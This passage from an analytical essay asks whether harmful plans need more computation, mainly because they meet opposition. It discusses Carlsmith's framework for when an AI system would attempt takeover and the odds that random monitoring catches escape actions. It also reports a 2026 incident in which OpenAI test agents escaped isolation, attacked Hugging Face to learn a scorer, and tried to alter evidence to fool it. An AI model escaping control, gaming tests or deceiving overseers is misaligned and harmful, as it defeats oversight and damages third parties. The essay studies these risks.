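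The main reply is that the firm doesn't need to predict individuals. If only the number of people choosing each response matters, ten residents have 1,001 possible combined responses instead of 9.8 million. Large crowds can also be easier to predict than small groups. Suppose each person independently has a 30% chance of objecting. In a group of ten, usually between zero and six people will object, which could mean no trouble or a majority against the plan. In a crowd of 1,000, between 27% and 33% will almost always object.

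Models called *mean-field games*, which Garrido-Merchán also covers, take this idea to its limit by replacing a very large population with its average behaviour. Each agent responds to that average instead of to particular people, so the planner has to predict one changing distribution, however many people there are.

Aggregate predictions depend on people acting more or less independently. If all 1,000 residents follow one lawyer's advice, there will be either no objections or 1,000, and the average of 300 is useless as a forecast. Scattered objections are also less likely to stop a factory than a joint campaign. A town is therefore hardest to predict when its residents can coordinate to change course as a group.

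Large groups often fail to coordinate. In a dispute, this hampers the people resisting the plan, so a planner may not have to prepare for their best joint response. Kokotajlo compares this to the public's relationship with OpenAI. He argues that many people do not want the company to gain unaccountable power, but they cannot agree on which of its actions are alarming. Lukas Finnveden replied that a few non-profits might achieve little, but the government and most of civil society acting together could have a substantial effect.

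A planner can exploit poor coordination among its opponents only while it lasts. Communication can let many separate opponents act as one well-informed opponent, and the planner may have little warning before this happens. The planner could save computation by modelling its opponents' average behaviour, but it would be relying on them not to organise.

### Measurements with passive and responding opponents

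Researchers could directly measure how much computation opposition adds by giving one AI system the same task with and without human opponents. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have done this, either in strategy games or in cyber exercises with active defenders. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and nobody tries to stop the system from finishing them. Tests of hacking ability often use undefended practice networks, so success in them does not show how the system would do against staff who notice an intrusion and respond.

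The Go experiments come closest to measuring how much more computation an adversary requires, because they compare KataGo's results against ordinary opponents with its results against one that was searching for its faults. But they measure how often KataGo wins, and nobody has found how much computation it would need to reliably beat a newly trained attacker.

A cyber exercise could fill this gap if researchers kept the network and the goal the same and changed only how the network's administrator behaved. The administrator could help the planning system, ignore it, follow a fixed security routine or adapt to what it does. In each case, the researchers would increase the system's computation until it succeeded, say, 80% of the time. Comparing the helpful and adapting administrators would show how much extra computation opposition requires for that task. Comparing the fixed routine with the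 adapting administrator would show how much of that increase comes from the administrator's ability to adapt.

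## Whether harmful plans are the ones that meet opposition

A cyber exercise like this could measure how much computation an opponent adds. The claim about harmful plans also depends on harmful plans facing opponents more often than benign ones do, which no such exercise can test.

### Four cases

| | Nobody resists | Somebody resists |
|---|---|---|
| Benign plan | A charity opens a clinic that a town asked for | Police try to catch a gang that robs lorries |
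| Harmful plan | Oil companies sell leaded petrol | The gang tries to rob a lorry |

The clinic and the robbery fit the claim that harmful plans are the ones that meet opposition. The charity can plan its clinic as a list of steps, but the gang planning the robbery needs a response to whatever the driver and the police might do.

Benign plans can meet opposition too. People who try to stop a harmful plan face an opponent, as when a gang changes its routes in response to new police patrols. Many other benign plans have opponents who are doing nothing wrong. A firm may have to defend a sound permit in court or win customers from a rival.

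Leaded petrol does not fit the claim either. Oil companies began selling it in the 1920s because the lead stopped engines from knocking. The deaths of workers making the additive caused a public dispute, but motorists then bought the fuel for decades with little resistance. The lead harmed children's brains slowly, so few people noticed, and nobody could trace one child's difficulties to one car. Many of the people breathing the fumes also bought the fuel.

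Harm that is spread thinly may meet no resistance even if everyone knows about it. Suppose a factory saves £1 million a year by not filtering its smoke, and the smoke costs each of 500,000 people £10 a year. The total harm is five times the saving, but nobody will spend £200 on a lawyer to recover £10. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to defend a shared interest for this reason.

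Nobody has measured how often each of the four cases occurs, but an example with invented numbers shows how the claim depends on those frequencies. Suppose a plan takes ten hours of computing if somebody resists it and one hour if nobody does, and that 60% of harmful plans and 30% of benign ones meet resistance. Harmful plans then take 6.4 hours on average and benign plans take 3.7, which is less than a twofold difference even though resistance makes planning take ten times as long.

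A planner can also choose a plan that is easier than average. If one of the 40% of harmful plans that meet no resistance would serve its purpose, the planner needs only one hour, plus whatever modelling it takes to predict which plans people will resist. The claim therefore holds for a given goal only if every harmful way of reaching that goal meets resistance.

### Concealment as a constraint and as a game

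Defenders of the claim can answer that if people knew about the plans that matter most, such as a plan to seize control of a country, they would certainly resist them. The planner would therefore have to conceal such a plan. How much computation concealment adds depends on what the observer does.

Suppose the observer is passive and only checks each step against a fixed set of rules. The planner can succeed if ∃m₁ ∃m₂ … such that the steps reach the goal and each one looks acceptable. This condition has no "for every" ranging over the observer's moves, so a single sequence of steps is still enough. The observer's rules only exclude some steps, as the rules of chess make some moves illegal. If the rules can be checked in polynomial time, a problem that was in NP stays in NP.

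With 30 possible steps at each of ten turns, there are 590 trillion courses of action. If only 20 of the 30 steps look acceptable, about 10 trillion courses remain, so an exhaustive search is smaller. A search that stops at the first success takes no more tries than before if a course's chance of working is unrelated to how acceptable it looks. It takes far more if the rules exclude most of the courses that work, as with the deceptive planner that needed 100,000 tries instead of 1,000.

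An observer who inspects steps at random is part of a chance environment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that would need five harmful actions to escape from its developers. If the developers inspect one action in 1,000, they will miss all five 99.5% of the time. They would have to inspect about 45% of the system's actions to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the five.

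An observer who investigates is an opponent. After each step, the investigator chooses what to examine next based on what has already come out, so the condition becomes ∃m₁ ∀r₁ ∃m₂ ∀r₂ …, where the replies are now enquiries. If an inspector visits a firm five times and can ask one of three questions at each visit, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible lines of questioning. A firm with something to hide needs answers that are consistent along all of them, whereas an honest firm can look up what happened.

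Investigators also face a hard problem, because they see only part of what the planner does. Deciding whether a player with a partial view can force a win is 2-EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, guaranteeing detection therefore provably takes more computation than deciding who wins at chess on a large board.

Many observers are passive until something looks wrong. To be certain of success, a planner has to prepare in advance for an investigation that may never come. A planner willing to risk failure can skip this preparation, and finding a plan is then no harder than finding one that only has to satisfy a passive observer.

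### Whether a planner would choose a fight

A planner that expects resistance can also decide the plan is not worth it. In 2024, Carlsmith proposed a framework for when an AI system would rationally try to take over the world. The system must be able to make and carry out takeover plans, and it must care about outcomes far enough ahead to include a takeover's benefits. Its incentives must also favour the attempt, which depends on how much it wants what a takeover would bring, how reluctant it is to do what a takeover requires, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how good its best alternative is.

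In a simplified form, let p be the system's estimate of its chance of success. Let S be the value it places on success after allowing for its reluctance, F the value of a failed attempt, and B the value of the best alternative. An attempt is worthwhile if

pS + (1 − p)F > B

If S is 100, F is −50 and B is 60, a takeover is the better choice for the system only if its chance of success is above 73%. If success is almost certain, F hardly matters, and the system only has to compare S with B. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for worrying about AI relies heavily on this situation, in which a system could take over very easily and in many ways. If a takeover is harder, the system's choice becomes much more complicated.

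The AI researcher Matthew Barnett replied that a takeover could be easy and still be a bad choice. An AI system capable of violent takeover could probably also become very rich through trade, compromise and law. If it could take 100 units of resources by force but lose three in the fighting, and trade would bring it 98, trade would be the better choice even if victory were certain. Barnett added that people have different values yet rarely try to overthrow everyone else by force. This is weak evidence about AI systems far more capable than people, because people have roughly similar abilities and are restrained by laws, as Carlsmith had noted in an earlier report.

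Kokotajlo answered that the question of how easy a takeover would be already included such costs. He thought people should also worry about peaceful, lawful takeovers. In one example, AI systems invent an ideology so compelling that people worship them and willingly starve to feed the robot economy. In another, AI systems bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution, and their factories multiply across the ocean floor until the oceans boil. He called these examples extreme and said there were many milder ones.

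Barnett considered the second example violent and unlawful. Kokotajlo replied that the AI systems could use legal lobbying instead of bribes, and that people do not usually call pollution violence. Barnett thought it was very hard to tell honest persuasion from propaganda in imagined futures. He also thought that a peaceful and lawful transfer of power to AI systems would not be very bad in itself, so the two disagree partly about what counts as harm.

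Barnett describes the resources lost in conflict and the risk of defeat, which are separate from the computation needed to plan. A firm needs hardly any planning to drive a bulldozer through a barricade but may face the consequences for years, while a firm that wins a complicated lawsuit may lose only the time its lawyers spent thinking. A planner with unlimited computing power would still have to consider these losses and risks, and reducing them would not make planning easier.

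Both arguments nevertheless count against the claim that harmful plans take more computation. If Barnett is right, a capable planner avoids violent plans because they are wasteful, whether or not they are hard to find. If Kokotajlo is right, the planner may find a harmful plan that people accept, so it doesn't have to plan for resistance.

In later work, Carlsmith considered how people could make cooperation more attractive to AI systems. In the numerical example, if the value of the best alternative rose from 60 to 80, the system would need an 87% chance of success, instead of 73%, to justify attempting a takeover. A takeover plan would be no harder to find, but the system would have less reason to carry it out.

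Carlsmith lists several difficulties with rewarding a system for cooperating. People would have to find out what the system wants, although they could offer resources that are useful for almost any goal. The system would have to believe that people will give it the reward, and the reward would have to depend on its cooperation. People would also need other safeguards to stop the system from taking the reward. Carlsmith thinks the hardest part is making the reward large enough to change the system's choice while keeping it worth giving. He is most hopeful about rewards that the system wants soon and could not seize in time.

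One critic of the framework expected AI systems to place almost no value on any arrangement people would offer, because the two sides would want such different things. The critic thought a system steered towards harmless plans would look for plans that seemed harmless but shifted power in its favour. It would then be planning under the constraint a passive observer imposes, so the outcome would depend on how actively people investigated.

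### How easily AI systems win consent

If AI systems can easily persuade people to accept their plans, they have less need to plan against resistance. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations.

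In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more the human persuaders changed ratings than the control conversation did, and how much further the AI systems changed them.

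| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | Additional effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the humans except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also helped choose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. Forty-three debaters returned after coaching that let them study the AI system's methods, but they still did not match it.

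AI systems were also better than humans at persuading people who disagreed. Of the participants who opposed the proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they provided. They made about 37 factual claims in each conversation. When limited to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims.

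The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion also changed behaviour. Participants talked to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the change in attitudes did not last. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, typically about ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. A temporary effect may be enough to win a single vote or signature, but anyone whose plan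 needs people's consent for years would have to keep persuading them.

The experiments suggest that winning consent can take little planning. In the policy conversations, the researchers told the AI systems to follow one general strategy, providing information, and the systems replied almost instantly, without a long search through possible replies.

However, nobody in these experiments was trying to persuade people to accept serious harm to themselves. Participants had volunteered for paid conversations and had at most £1 to lose. Each conversation also had only one persuader. A town deciding whether to accept a dangerous factory would also hear from the factory's opponents, who could use the same AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues describe elections and fundraising as contests between rival persuaders, but did not test what happens when both sides address the same person.

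### An attack with little thought for the defenders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were operating with reduced safeguards and acted against the goals of their tasks. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, analysed about 1,300 records of what the agents did, including the reasoning they wrote as they worked.

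The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a program with a known security flaw to use to obtain a secret string of characters. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

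The agents had already worked out how to calculate the secret strings, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they had calculated.

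The agents therefore aimed much of their planning at an automated scorer that did not exist. At least 20% of the agents in the records expressed a clear interest in altering the evidence of what they had done, and the investigators found that the aim was always to deceive the scorer, never people. The imagined scorer was more like a passive observer than an investigator, since it would check a finished record against fixed rules.

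The agents thought much less about the people defending Hugging Face. They often reasoned about automated security checks, but in the examples the investigators saw, they mostly dealt with a check when it blocked their next step. They very rarely reasoned about how to keep people from detecting them. After Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, one agent guessed that heavy traffic had overloaded the service and decided to wait for it to recover. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

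Moral objections rarely stopped the agents. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but the investigators describe only one that refused to take part. In Carlsmith's terms, the agents' reluctance was usually too weak to outweigh the expected gain.

For some time the agents met little resistance, partly because people had not understood what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), by the software developer Simon Willison, recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and found they had already been cancelled. Hugging Face had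 noticed the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI.

This case shows that AI agents can cause serious harm without first working out how people will respond. The agents here planned more as if no one would oppose them, taking the next available step and trying something else when it failed. A harmful plan therefore does not always need the extra computation that planning against opponents can require.

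One case cannot show how common this is. The agents ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims in a heading that the safeguards in its products would have detected the incident. If that is correct, similar agents in ordinary use might have met resistance much sooner. No one compared the computation used in the attack with the amount needed for a benign task of similar difficulty.

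The evidence about the agents' reasoning also has gaps. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, and those systems made mistakes. Many records were incomplete, and the searches could have missed a few agents that planned for a human response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, although the investigators said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a forum copy of the account, criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms.

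One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. We can learn less from it about a planner that seeks lasting control, because these agents were only trying to pass a test and did not need to keep their access. They were first able to read files on Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. Most had stopped running by then, probably because an outside process had shut them down, so it is unclear how long they could have lasted against defenders actively trying to remove them.
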